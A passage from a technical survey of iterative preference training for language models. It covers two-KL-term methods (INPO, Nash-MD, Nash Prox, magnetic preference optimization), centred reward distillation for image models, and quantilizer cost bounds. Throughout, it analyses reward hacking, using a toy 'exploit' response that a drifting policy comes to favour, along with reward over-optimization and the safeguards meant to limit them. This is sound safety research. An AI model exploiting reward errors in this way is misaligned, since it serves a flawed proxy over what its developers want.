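Here $\kappa_0$ is the average reciprocal of the starting model's probability for its top response, so a large value indicates high uncertainty. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its top response to any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the next most likely one. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

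Fu and colleagues emphasise that $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. But their definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The sum $A+B_T$ is therefore at most $2/\sqrt c$ after one round and at least $1/\sqrt c$ after any number of rounds. Iteration can improve the bound by at most a factor of two, so the bound doesn't show that many rounds succeed where one fails.

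The bound is also very loose for long responses. If a model gives its top choice 90% probability at each of 100 tokens, the response made of those choices has probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Then $1/\sqrt c$ is at least 194, and $n$ would have to reach roughly 38,000 before $1/\sqrt{nc}$ fell to 1, even without the other factors. Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 pairs per round. Fu and colleagues note that their guarantees for specific models cover only linear ones, and that extending them to modern language models remains an open problem.

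Greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step, can miss the likeliest full response if that response has a probability of one half or less. Sharpening, which makes the model more confident in its likeliest responses, can raise that probability above one half, and greedy decoding then finds the response. This improves accuracy when the model's likeliest response is usually right.

However, the most likely response may not contain the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, in six equally likely wordings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time in a single wording. Each right wording then has a probability of 0.1. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities once cuts the right answer's total to 27%, and doing so again cuts it to 2%. Majority voting avoids this by counting answers instead of wordings. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, voting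 over 32 samples raised the starting Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 70.7%.

The simplified reward also behaves differently from a real judge. Each extra token usually lowers a response's log-probability, so the reward tends to favour short answers, but Yuan and colleagues' model wrote longer ones every round. Its judging also started from human rankings, which gave it some information from outside the loop. The theory therefore describes how a model reinforces its own preferences, but not how much a real judge corrects them.

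Keeping $\pi_0$ as the reference would change the recursion even if the model still supplied its own reward. If $a_t$ is the power on $\pi_0$ after round $t$, then $a_{t+1}=1+a_t/\beta$. At $\beta=1$ the power grows by one each round instead of doubling. At $\beta=2$ it never exceeds 2, so the 60/40 split can't go beyond 69/31, whereas with a refreshed reference at the same $\beta$ the power grows by half every round without limit. Below $\beta=1$ the power grows without limit even with the fixed reference, because each round multiplies it by $1/\beta$, which is greater than 1, before adding one.

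## Keeping a fixed target while the centre of each step moves

A refreshed reference keeps each update small but no longer keeps the finished model near the starting checkpoint $\pi_0$. An objective with two KL terms can do both. One term penalises departure from the current policy, so its centre moves as training proceeds. The other penalises departure from $\pi_0$ throughout training.

In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) use the first term for stability and the second to help avoid reward hacking, their name for exploiting errors in the reward.

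### Where two penalties settle

Suppose the reward $r$ stays the same throughout. Each step then solves

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the price of leaving the starting checkpoint and $\kappa$ is the price of leaving the current policy. (In trust-region DPO, $\tau$ was a refresh interval. Here it is a price.) Write $\eta=\tau+\kappa$. The two penalties then add up to a single penalty of price $\eta$ towards a geometric mixture of the two models, which averages their log-probabilities with weights $\tau/\eta$ and $1-\tau/\eta$ and rescales the result. The closed form for a single reference therefore still applies:

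$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_0^{\,\tau/\eta}\;\pi_t^{\,1-\tau/\eta}\;e^{r/\eta}.$$

If the current policy has tilt $c_t$, so that $\pi_t\propto\pi_0\,e^{c_t r}$, substituting it gives

$$c_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)c_t+\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad c_t=\frac{1}{\tau}\left[1-\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)^{t}\right].$$

Each step removes a fraction $\tau/\eta$ of the existing tilt and adds $1/\eta$, so the two balance when the tilt is $1/\tau$. If $\tau=0$, none of the old tilt is removed, and it grows by $1/\eta$ per step without limit.

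For the example with a dull response, a good one and an exploit, the table compares keeping a fixed target ($\tau=1$, $\eta=5$) with refreshing alone at the same $\eta$.

| Steps | Tilt with fixed target | Exploit's share | Tilt with refreshing alone | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.3% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.5% | 2 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.6% | 4 | 32.1% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.6% | 10 | 99.6% |

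The fixed term also pulls back a policy that has already gone too far. If training starts at a tilt of 4, where the exploit makes up 32% of outputs, the next step lowers the tilt to 3.4 and the exploit's share to 19%, even though the reward still ranks the exploit highest.

The limit $1/\tau$ doesn't contain $\eta$, so the penalty on each step affects only how fast training reaches the limit. A single exact round against a frozen $\pi_0$ with $\beta=\tau$ would produce the same policy. The moving term therefore doesn't improve the optimum, but it helps during training because small steps are easier to take with noisy gradients and a limited number of samples.

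A fixed target does not guarantee a good result. In the example, average true quality is 0.22 at a tilt of 1 and reaches about 0.48 at a tilt of 3, so $\tau=1$ constrains training too much and $\tau=1/3$ would be about right. With $\tau=0.1$, training would settle at a tilt of 10, where the model would produce the exploit 99.6% of the time. The developer still has to choose $\tau$ well, but the fixed term keeps that choice in effect however long training runs.

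If the reward changes from step to step, the exponent after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)^{T-k}r_k,$$

so old rewards fade. With $\tau/\eta=0.2$, a reward from ten steps ago counts about a tenth as much as the newest one. Under refreshing alone, every past reward keeps its full weight, including the mistaken ones. Fading helps with a mistake that a later labeller corrects. A mistake that every labeller repeats still settles at $1/\tau$ times its size.

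The same calculation applies to an exploration bonus, an extra reward for responses whose quality is still uncertain. With a fixed target, the bonus eventually stops influencing the policy after the algorithm stops adding it. Without one, the bonus stays in the exponent permanently. The fixed target also preserves some variety, since the settled policy in the example has an entropy of 0.57 nats, against 0.03 after refreshing alone. But it preserves only the variety that $\pi_0$ already had, so exploring responses that $\pi_0$ almost never writes would still require a bonus.

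### The preference game

Many of the methods with two KL terms come from research that drops the Bradley–Terry model and its assumption that each response has a score. These methods work directly with $P(y\succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows why scores can be the wrong way to summarise preferences. Its example has three answers and three equally common kinds of people. One kind prefers the second answer to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and the last prefers the third to the second. Each is indifferent about the other pairs. The second answer then beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each two times in three, and no assignment of scores can reproduce that cycle.

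If the people who prefer the second answer to the first are slightly less common than the others, a reward model gives the first answer the highest score, and a policy that maximises the score always gives that answer. If they are slightly more common, the policy always gives the second answer. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For this population, that policy gives each answer about a third of the time, and a slight change in the population changes these probabilities only slightly.

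That policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the average win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$. In the regularized game, each player also pays for leaving the starting checkpoint:

$$J(\pi,\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_0).$$

The first player wants $J$ to be large and the second wants it to be small. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium $\pi^*$, and both players use it. At equilibrium $\pi^*$ is the best reply to itself, so the closed form applies with the win rate in place of the reward:

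$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*)}{\tau}\right).$$

This is the settled policy again, with a tilt of $1/\tau$ on the win rate. The game also limits how far the equilibrium $\pi^*$ can be from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Since $\pi^*$ scores at least one half against any opponent, including $\pi_0$, we have $P(\pi^*\succ\pi_0)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)\ge\frac12$. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the divergence is at most $1/(2\tau)$ nats.

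Refreshing the reference also causes a problem with cyclic preferences that it does not cause with a fixed reward. Plain mirror descent on the unregularized objective refreshes its reference at every step, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that in such games its latest policy circles the equilibrium, while only the average of all past policies approaches it. To use that average, a developer would have to store and run every past model. Adding a fixed regularization term makes the latest policy itself converge, a property called last-iterate convergence.

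### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, builds the two penalties into a single mixture. At each step it forms

$$\bar\pi_t\propto\pi_0^{\,\tau/\eta}\,\pi_t^{\,1-\tau/\eta}$$

and takes a mirror-descent step from there:

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\bar\pi_t\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\bar\pi_t)}{\eta}\right).$$

The mixture appears twice, as the centre of the step and as the opponent that sets the win rate. (Munos and colleagues write $\eta$ for the step size, which is $1/\eta$ in the notation used here.)

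Their theorem bounds the remaining distance to the regularized equilibrium:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})\le\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)+\frac{2}{\eta^2}.$$

The factor $1-\tau/\eta$ is the same one as in the tilt calculation, and it comes entirely from the fixed target. With $\tau=0$ it equals 1, and the bound guarantees no progress. The term $2/\eta^2$ comes from taking finite steps. If $\eta$ grows as $\tau(t+2)/2$, so that the steps shrink over time, the divergence after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. Halving $\tau$ makes this bound four times larger, so the guarantee is weaker when the fixed penalty is weaker.

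The mixture is hard to sample from when the policies are language models. Averaging two models' log-probabilities for one response is easy, but drawing a sample requires the mixture's probabilities over all responses. Munos and colleagues instead sample from a policy that approximates the mixture, which means running both models to generate text.

Munos and colleagues tested a policy-gradient version of their method on summarization, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Every variant kept the same fixed penalty for diverging from the supervised model, and only the opponent changed. The starting checkpoint's weight in the opponent ranged from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (playing only against the starting checkpoint). The variant with a weight of 0.125 won 59% of comparisons against pure self-play and 84% against the variant with a weight of 1. Variants with weights of 0.25 and 0.375 won only 50% and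 55% against pure self-play, so the advantage of mixing over self-play is uneven. Playing only against the starting checkpoint did clearly worse than mixing or self-play. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately and say they meant the experiment to illustrate the approach, not to rank the methods.

### Iterative Nash policy optimization

Zhang and colleagues avoid sampling from the mixture. In their algorithm, iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), the current policy $\pi_t$ supplies both the responses and the opponent. The loss of a candidate policy is

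$$\ell_t(\pi)=-P(\pi\succ\pi_t)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

Minimising this outright would give the best reply to $\pi_t$, and best replies can jump about. With the three answers above and a small $\tau$, the best reply to a policy that favours the first answer favours the second, the best reply to that favours the third, and the next returns to the first. INPO therefore replaces $\ell_t$ by its linear approximation at $\pi_t$ and adds a penalty $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)$. The slope of $\ell_t$ at a response $y$ is

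$$-P(y\succ\pi_t)+\tau\left(\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right),$$

and the mirror-descent step multiplies $\pi_t(y)$ by the exponential of minus this slope divided by $\eta$. The constant 1 disappears in the rescaling, and the log-ratio moves a fraction $\tau/\eta$ of the weight from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_t)}{\eta}\right)\pi_0(y)^{\tau/\eta}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}.$$

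This update differs from Nash-MD only in its opponent. If a fixed reward replaces the win rate, it becomes the update that settles at a tilt of $1/\tau$.

To train a network towards this policy, the algorithm would seem to need the win rate of every response, which is expensive to estimate. Zhang and colleagues show that single comparisons are enough. Let $\Delta_\theta$, $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_t$ be the margins of the trained model, the starting checkpoint and the current policy on a pair. Their loss on that pair is

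$$\left(\Delta_\theta-\Big[\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Delta_0+\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)\Delta_t\Big]-\frac{1}{2\eta}\right)^2.$$

This is the IPO loss with a mixed reference margin instead of a single one. Each comparison is a noisy label, but a given response is compared with many others drawn from $\pi_t$, and the squared loss averages over them. The policy that minimises the expected loss is therefore exactly $\pi_{t+1}$, but only if both responses in each pair are independent samples from $\pi_t$.

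If a pair receives the same label every round, its margin grows without limit under IPO with a refreshed reference, but under INPO the mixed margin makes the total gain level off at $1/(2\tau)$ nats.

Zhang and colleagues also prove last-iterate convergence. If $\eta$ grows over time as in Nash-MD, the divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $32C^2/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $C \ge 1$. Unlike Nash-MD's bound, this one assumes a fixed limit on the size of the log-ratio between each policy in the sequence and $\pi_0$, for every response. $C$ grows with that limit when the limit is large.

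### INPO in practice

The experiments used $\eta=0.005$, which Zhang and colleagues chose from five values, and set $\tau$ to a third of $\eta$ without tuning it. These penalties are very weak. At $\tau\approx0.0017$, the equilibrium may lie up to 300 nats from the starting checkpoint, whereas best-of-60,000 sampling moves about 10 nats. The convergence bound is also uninformative at this strength, because after three rounds it allows a divergence of more than two million nats.

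Three rounds are also too few for the fixed target to have much effect. A pair with the same label every round should gain a total of 100 nats after the first round, 167 after the second and 211 after the third. Without the fixed term, the totals would be 100, 200 and 300. With it, the total would eventually settle at 300.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, starting from a supervised checkpoint and using new prompts in each round. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and a separate preference model picked the best and worst through a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons. For evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo judged responses on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, with the AlpacaEval 2 scores corrected for length.

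| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| Self-play preference optimization | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO without the fixed term | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

Self-play preference optimization, a related method, estimates each response's win rate and has no fixed penalty. INPO scores 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2, 14.1 points above iterative DPO, but 13.1 of those points remain when $\tau$ is zero. Most of the gain therefore comes from something other than the fixed penalty, probably the squared loss or its large target margin.

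The fixed term added between 1.0 and 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1 to 1.3 on Arena-Hard, depending on whether a preference model or an ordinary reward model supplied the labels. AlpacaEval 2 has only about 800 questions and Arena-Hard about 500, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. All six comparisons, counting MT-Bench, favoured the fixed term, so a small benefit is likely. Zhang and colleagues call the margin clear, which overstates these results.

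The pairs in these runs also violate the loss's assumption that the two responses are sampled independently. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of eight responses, and the researchers dropped any pair whose winner failed to beat its loser in a final comparison. This selection makes the better response win far more reliably than it would in a random pair, so the trained margins are probably larger than the theory prescribes.

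Zhang and colleagues tested for side effects on six other benchmarks. When training started from the supervised checkpoint, the average score rose from 55.5 to 60.0. When it started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3, which had already been through preference training, the average barely changed, from 57.8 to 57.9. However, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 47.6 to 42.6. Iterative DPO lowered it slightly more, to 41.5. A weak fixed term did not prevent this drop, and it is hard to tell whether a stronger one would have without a measured divergence for each run.

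### Nash Prox

INPO's ablation removes the fixed term and keeps the moving one. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) provides the opposite test, which starts with a fixed reference and adds a moving centre.

Tiapkin and colleagues first analyse a simple algorithm in which the model plays against itself and follows the gradient of the regularized game, with only a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. They show that this is equivalent to an online version of IPO. Their proof of convergence for neural-network-like policies works only if the penalty is strong enough, because an update that improves the policy against the current opponent also changes the opponent. With a weak penalty, the best reply may move further than the policy does, and training may never settle. They do not know whether this condition is necessary or only a limitation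 of their proof, but in their small experiments training with a weak penalty did not improve steadily.

A developer who wants a weak penalty towards $\pi_0$ is then in difficulty, because strengthening it for stability would change the equilibrium. The proximal point method, a standard technique from optimization, solves this by adding a penalty towards the previous solution $\pi_k$. In the notation used here, each outer step finds the equilibrium of a game with price $\tau$ towards $\pi_0$ and price $\kappa$ towards $\pi_k$. The two anchors merge into one:

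$$\tilde\pi_k\propto\pi_0^{\,\tau/(\tau+\kappa)}\,\pi_k^{\,\kappa/(\tau+\kappa)},$$

and the step becomes an ordinary regularized game at price $\tau+\kappa$ around $\tilde\pi_k$. The stronger price makes the inner game easy to solve by self-play. As $\pi_k$ approaches the equilibrium of the original game, the extra penalty has less and less effect, and the solution it settles on is unchanged. Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for this combination without a minimum strength for $\tau$.

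INPO computes win rates against the current policy and takes one step, whereas the proximal method keeps the anchors fixed while the model and its opponent move together to the equilibrium of the inner game.

The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces $\pi_k$ with a moving average of the trained weights instead of solving each inner game to the end. The average is updated at every step, as in trust-region DPO's soft updates. If it takes in a fraction $\alpha$ of the new weights each time, one inner game lasts about $1/\alpha$ steps. Tiapkin and colleagues found it helpful to reduce $\alpha$ during training, so that the average moves more slowly over time.

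The same moving average that left trust-region IPO without a resting point has one here. The loss on a pair is

$$\left(\Delta_\theta-\frac{\tau\Delta_0+\kappa\Delta_{\text{avg}}}{\tau+\kappa}-\frac{p-\frac12}{\tau+\kappa}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{avg}}$ is the margin of the averaged model and $p$ is the estimated probability that the first response wins. Once the average has caught up with the policy, $\Delta_{\text{avg}}=\Delta_\theta$, and the loss is zero when

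$$\Delta_\theta-\Delta_0=\frac{p-\frac12}{\tau}.$$

The policy can stay at the margin that satisfies the condition. Without the fixed term, $\tau$ would be zero, and no finite margin would satisfy the condition unless $p$ were one half.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on a synthetic game with cyclic preferences, using a moving penalty ten times as strong as the fixed one. Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium than Nash-MD, online IPO, online DPO and EGPO, an extragradient method. Online DPO diverged. If the reward were fixed, a policy trained at that ratio would close one eleventh of its remaining gap to the final tilt with each outer step, so the gap would halve in about seven steps.

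The experiments also included a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained from a supervised checkpoint. A small judge model supplied the preferences during training, and a different, 27-billion-parameter model compared the finished models. The table shows how often Nash Prox won.

| Opponent | Nash Prox win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 94.3% |
| Online DPO | 53.4% |
| Online IPO | 56.3% |

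The 99.9% confidence intervals for the last two rows are about ±1.7 points, so the choice of test prompts doesn't explain the differences. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Online IPO is the useful comparison because it has the same penalty towards $\pi_0$ and mainly lacks the penalty towards a moving centre. Adding a moving centre to a fixed target gave a modest but clear improvement on preference. The test did not measure whether the models exploited the training judge, and the final judge is also a language model, so it may share some of the training judge's errors.

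### Magnetic preference optimization

Wang and colleagues use the two-term step but reject the idea that the fixed target should decide where training ends. Their magnetic preference optimization adapts magnetic mirror descent, which pulls the policy towards a "magnet" policy and penalizes it for leaving the current one. While the magnet stays at $\pi_0$, the step is the same as the one above. The guarantee is stronger than INPO's, because for small enough steps the distance to the regularized equilibrium shrinks by the factor $\kappa/(\tau+\kappa)$ each time, with no leftover error term. This factor equals $1-\tau/\eta$, the one in the tilt calculation.

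Their objection is to the destination. The equilibrium of the regularized game is not the equilibrium of the original one, and they argue that it fails to reflect people's true preferences. A smaller $\tau$ brings the two closer but slows convergence. They therefore train in stages:

1. Hold the magnet still and train until the policy is near the regularized equilibrium.
2. Move the magnet to that equilibrium.
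3. Solve the new regularized game, and repeat.

Wang and colleagues prove that each stage, if solved exactly, brings the policy strictly closer to an equilibrium of the original game, and that the policies converge to one. In practice they can't tell when a stage has finished, so they replace the magnet with the current policy after a set number of iterations. Tiapkin and colleagues describe another method, COMAL, that moves its anchor in the same way for the same purpose.

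Moving the magnet brings the drift back because, with a fixed reward, the tilts of the stages add up, as they do for any refreshed reference. The total reaches $n/\tau$ after $n$ stages, though Wang and colleagues do not say this. The method is refreshed-reference training with a better-behaved inner loop. That inner loop helps with cyclic preferences, since the latest policy converges instead of circling, but it converges to whatever the preference model favours. If that model prefers the exploit in the three-response example to both alternatives, the unregularized equilibrium produces the exploit every time.

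Whether any remaining pull towards $\pi_0$ is a defect depends on how accurate the preference model is. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a measure of true preferences, so they see the pull as an error. Zhang and colleagues see it as a safeguard, because they treat the model as something that training can exploit.

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on safety. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model over three rounds of self-play and scored its answers with a separate cost model, where lower means safer. On one set of prompts, the cost fell from 6.37 to $-3.76$, $-8.96$ and $-11.38$ over the rounds, and on another it fell from 11.33 to $-3.86$. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered the cost on the first set only to $-4.18$. When GPT-4o compared answers to a set of test questions, it preferred the final model on 79.5% of them and the supervised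 checkpoint on 9.6%.

They also compared the moving magnet with a fixed one, and the moving magnet did significantly better. This is the most direct evidence for moving the magnet, but it has the same weakness as Xiong and colleagues' comparison on mathematics. At the same penalty strength, a fixed magnet allows less total movement, so the test can't distinguish a bad objective from a penalty that was too strong. The algorithm also uses one stored model as both magnet and opponent. If freezing the magnet also froze the opponent, some of the gap may have come from training against an opponent that never improved, which did poorly in the test without self-play.

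In a broader test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for four rounds. The average on six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95, while the score for multi-step reasoning over short stories fell from 42.32 to 40.87. Updating the reference policy over four rounds did not lower the average score, but four rounds are too few to show how drift would affect the model later.

### Centred reward distillation for images

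The same problem arises in training image generators, where its effects are easier to see. Zhu and colleagues developed a method called centred reward distillation for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Like DPO, it starts by solving the closed form for the reward. To cancel the unknown constant, they generate a group of images for each prompt, subtract a weighted average from both the reward and the log-ratio, and train the model to make the two match.

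A frozen reference in the log-ratio becomes a poor guide to the model's images as the model changes, so Zhu and colleagues update it as a slow moving average. If the reference follows the model too closely, the log-ratio falls towards zero and training becomes unstable. They therefore generate the training images with a separate, more up-to-date average, which keeps the data current while the reference lags behind.

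To limit the long-run drift, they add a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. Two details make this target different from a plain copy of $\pi_0$:

- **Guidance.** Image generators usually run with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt and gives better pictures. The model under training runs without it, for speed. Since the unguided pretrained model is weak, Zhu and colleagues anchor to the guided version.
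- **Adaptive strength.** They multiply the penalty on each image by its reward, scaled from 0 to 1. Bad images may change freely, while images that already score well stay close to the pretrained model, where further gains are more likely to come from loopholes.

Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two automatic rewards. One checks whether an image contains the right objects, counts, colours and positions, and the other checks whether software can read the text in it. They measured quality with scores not used in training, including ImageReward, a learned model of human preference. In the table, Flow-GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that treats each denoising step as an action, and DiffusionNFT is one that relies on a moving reference.

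| | Objects: reward | Objects: aesthetics | Objects: ImageReward | Text: reward | Text: aesthetics | Text: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 |
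| Centred reward distillation | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 |

The two Flow-GRPO rows show the effect of a KL penalty most clearly. The penalty left the object reward unchanged, lowered the text reward by 0.01, and improved both quality measures that training did not target. Without it, the model reached about the same reward but made worse pictures, a clear case of reward over-optimization.

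Zhu and colleagues compared settings of their own method using training curves and sample images. When the moving reference followed the model quickly, the reward rose sooner, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The model trained to render text then produced plain writing on flat backgrounds, which scored well on the reward but left out the rest of the prompt. Increasing the penalty for diverging from the pretrained model slowed training and usually gave better-looking images. The adaptive penalty recovered some of the speed with little loss of quality.

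The anchor also teaches the model to imitate guidance, which complicates the comparison with DiffusionNFT. Zhu and colleagues note that with no reward, their penalty would amount to distilling the guided model into the unguided one. Guidance alone can have a very large effect. In their tests of another method, Advantage Weighted Matching, adding guidance raised ImageReward on the text task from $-0.64$ to 0.96. Some of the advantage over DiffusionNFT may therefore come from a better target rather than from restraint. This is still useful to developers, since the fixed target can be any trusted model, and the starting checkpoint is only the usual choice.

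### What the second term costs

The fixed term keeps the policy short of the maximum proxy reward by design. In the three-response example, most of the lost reward would have come from the exploit. When the highest-scoring responses are good, the shortfall is a real loss, and it is largest on prompts where $\pi_0$ almost never produces them.

The memory needed depends on when the moving centre changes. INPO changes it only between rounds, so a developer can compute each pair's mixed margin before training and keep only the trained model in memory. Magnetic preference optimization stores one extra model, because its magnet and opponent are the same model. Nash Prox changes its centre at every step and needs the starting checkpoint, the average and the trained model in memory together. Training only a small adapter, a set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, greatly reduces the memory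 needed, and both Tiapkin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues do this.

Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because its existing implementation would have taken around a thousand GPU-hours per configuration, mainly to sample from the mixture.

The second term also adds settings to tune. INPO has two penalty weights, and Nash Prox has two plus a schedule for the average. Centred reward distillation has two penalty weights, two averaging rates and a rule for adapting one of the weights. In a run of only a few rounds, $\tau$ is hard to tune from the results because the policy is still far from where it would settle. A value that looks harmless after three rounds, as INPO's did on most tests, may in a longer run permit a hundred times more divergence than the developer would accept.

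## Cost bounds when each round's base distribution is the previous policy

A penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint protects a model only if the developer sets its strength to suit the reward's errors, which nobody knows in advance. Some researchers therefore want a guarantee that holds however wrong the reward is. They start with a base distribution they trust, such as the actions a competent person might take, and limit how many times more likely the agent can make any action than the base does. This guarantee covers harms that nobody has described, but only relative to the base. If each new policy becomes the base for the next round, the permitted factors multiply.

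### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the base distribution's actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best action it can find. MIRI, which announced her paper in *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem this addresses with an agent told to make money on the stock market without concern for whether it causes a crash.

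In preference training an action is a response. Let $\pi_0$ be the base, and let $T(y)$ be the total probability that the base gives to $y$ and to everything ranked above it, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. Then

$$Q_q(y)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(y)/q & \text{if } T(y)\le q,\\ \text{whatever probability is left} & \text{for the next response down,}\\ 0 & \text{for the rest.}\end{cases}$$

A quantilizer with $q=1$ imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-ranked action that the base ever takes (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

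In the three-response example, the good response and the exploit together make up exactly the top tenth of the base, so a 0.1-quantilizer drops the dull response and produces the good one with probability 0.99 and the exploit with probability 0.01. Unlike a reward tilt, it gives the exploit no extra weight for scoring twice as high under the reward model, because responses above the threshold keep their relative frequencies under the base. Average true quality is 0.98, about twice what the best exponential tilt achieves.

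The cost bound takes one line. Let $c(y)\ge 0$ be any cost. No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c]=\sum_y Q_q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\sum_y \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}\,c(y)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The same limit holds for the response $y$ at the boundary. If the responses above it have total base probability $A$, then $y$ gets probability $1-A/q$, which is at most $\pi_0(y)/q$ because $A+\pi_0(y)\ge q$.

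The proof doesn't require knowing $c$, so a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of its base for every non-negative cost function. If $c$ is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, catastrophes become at most ten times as frequent.

Conversely, if a policy makes some response more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a cost that falls entirely on that response breaks the bound. Guaranteeing the bound for every possible cost therefore requires capping the density ratio at $1/q$ everywhere. The most useful policy under that cap is the quantilizer, which puts as much probability as the cap allows on the best responses. *Explained simply quantilizers* treats this optimality result, rather than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, as the important part of Taylor's work.

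An exact penalised update also has a finite density ratio if the rewards have a finite range, but the ratio can be large. At $\beta=0.1$, if the best and worst rewards differ by one point, the ratio can be up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

### What the bound assumes

The proof requires costs that are never negative. Real outcomes also include benefits that the utility function omits, and selection can lose them. Suppose the hidden value of a response is $+1$ for 90% of the base's output and $-9$ for the other 10%, so the base averages zero. If the utility function ranks the bad tenth highest, a 0.1-quantilizer gets $-9$ every time. Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to this case, but the bound on the loss grows by $(1-q)/q$ times the largest hidden benefit. In the example, this extra term is 9.

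The case for quantilizing disappears when hidden gains have no upper limit. Carey proves that if hidden losses are limited and hidden gains are not, either plain optimization or plain imitation of the base has the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this last case as the right model for a fully general autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have large effects far downstream. It presents quantilizing as more promising for narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough.

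The bound also applies only to the exact distribution $Q_q$, not to a network trained to imitate it. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A developer can avoid this training by sampling several responses at the time of use and selecting one. If an agent draws $N$ responses from the base and outputs one of them, by whatever rule, no response becomes more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the base, because it must first appear among the $N$ draws. Best-of-$N$ sampling therefore has the same guarantee as a $1/N$-quantilizer. Its utility is slightly lower, since the best of ten samples averages the 91st percentile of the base, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer.

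The drawback is that each answer requires $N$ samples. To get best-of-1,000 quality from a single sample, developers have to train it into the model, and doing that in rounds takes the least compute.

### Repeating the selection

Suppose that the utility function stays the same and each round quantilizes the previous round's policy. One round replaces $T(y)$ with $T(y)/q$, or with 1 if that is smaller. A second round divides by $q$ again, which gives $T(y)/q^2$. After $K$ rounds the policy is exactly a $q^K$-quantilizer of the original base, and the bound on its cost is

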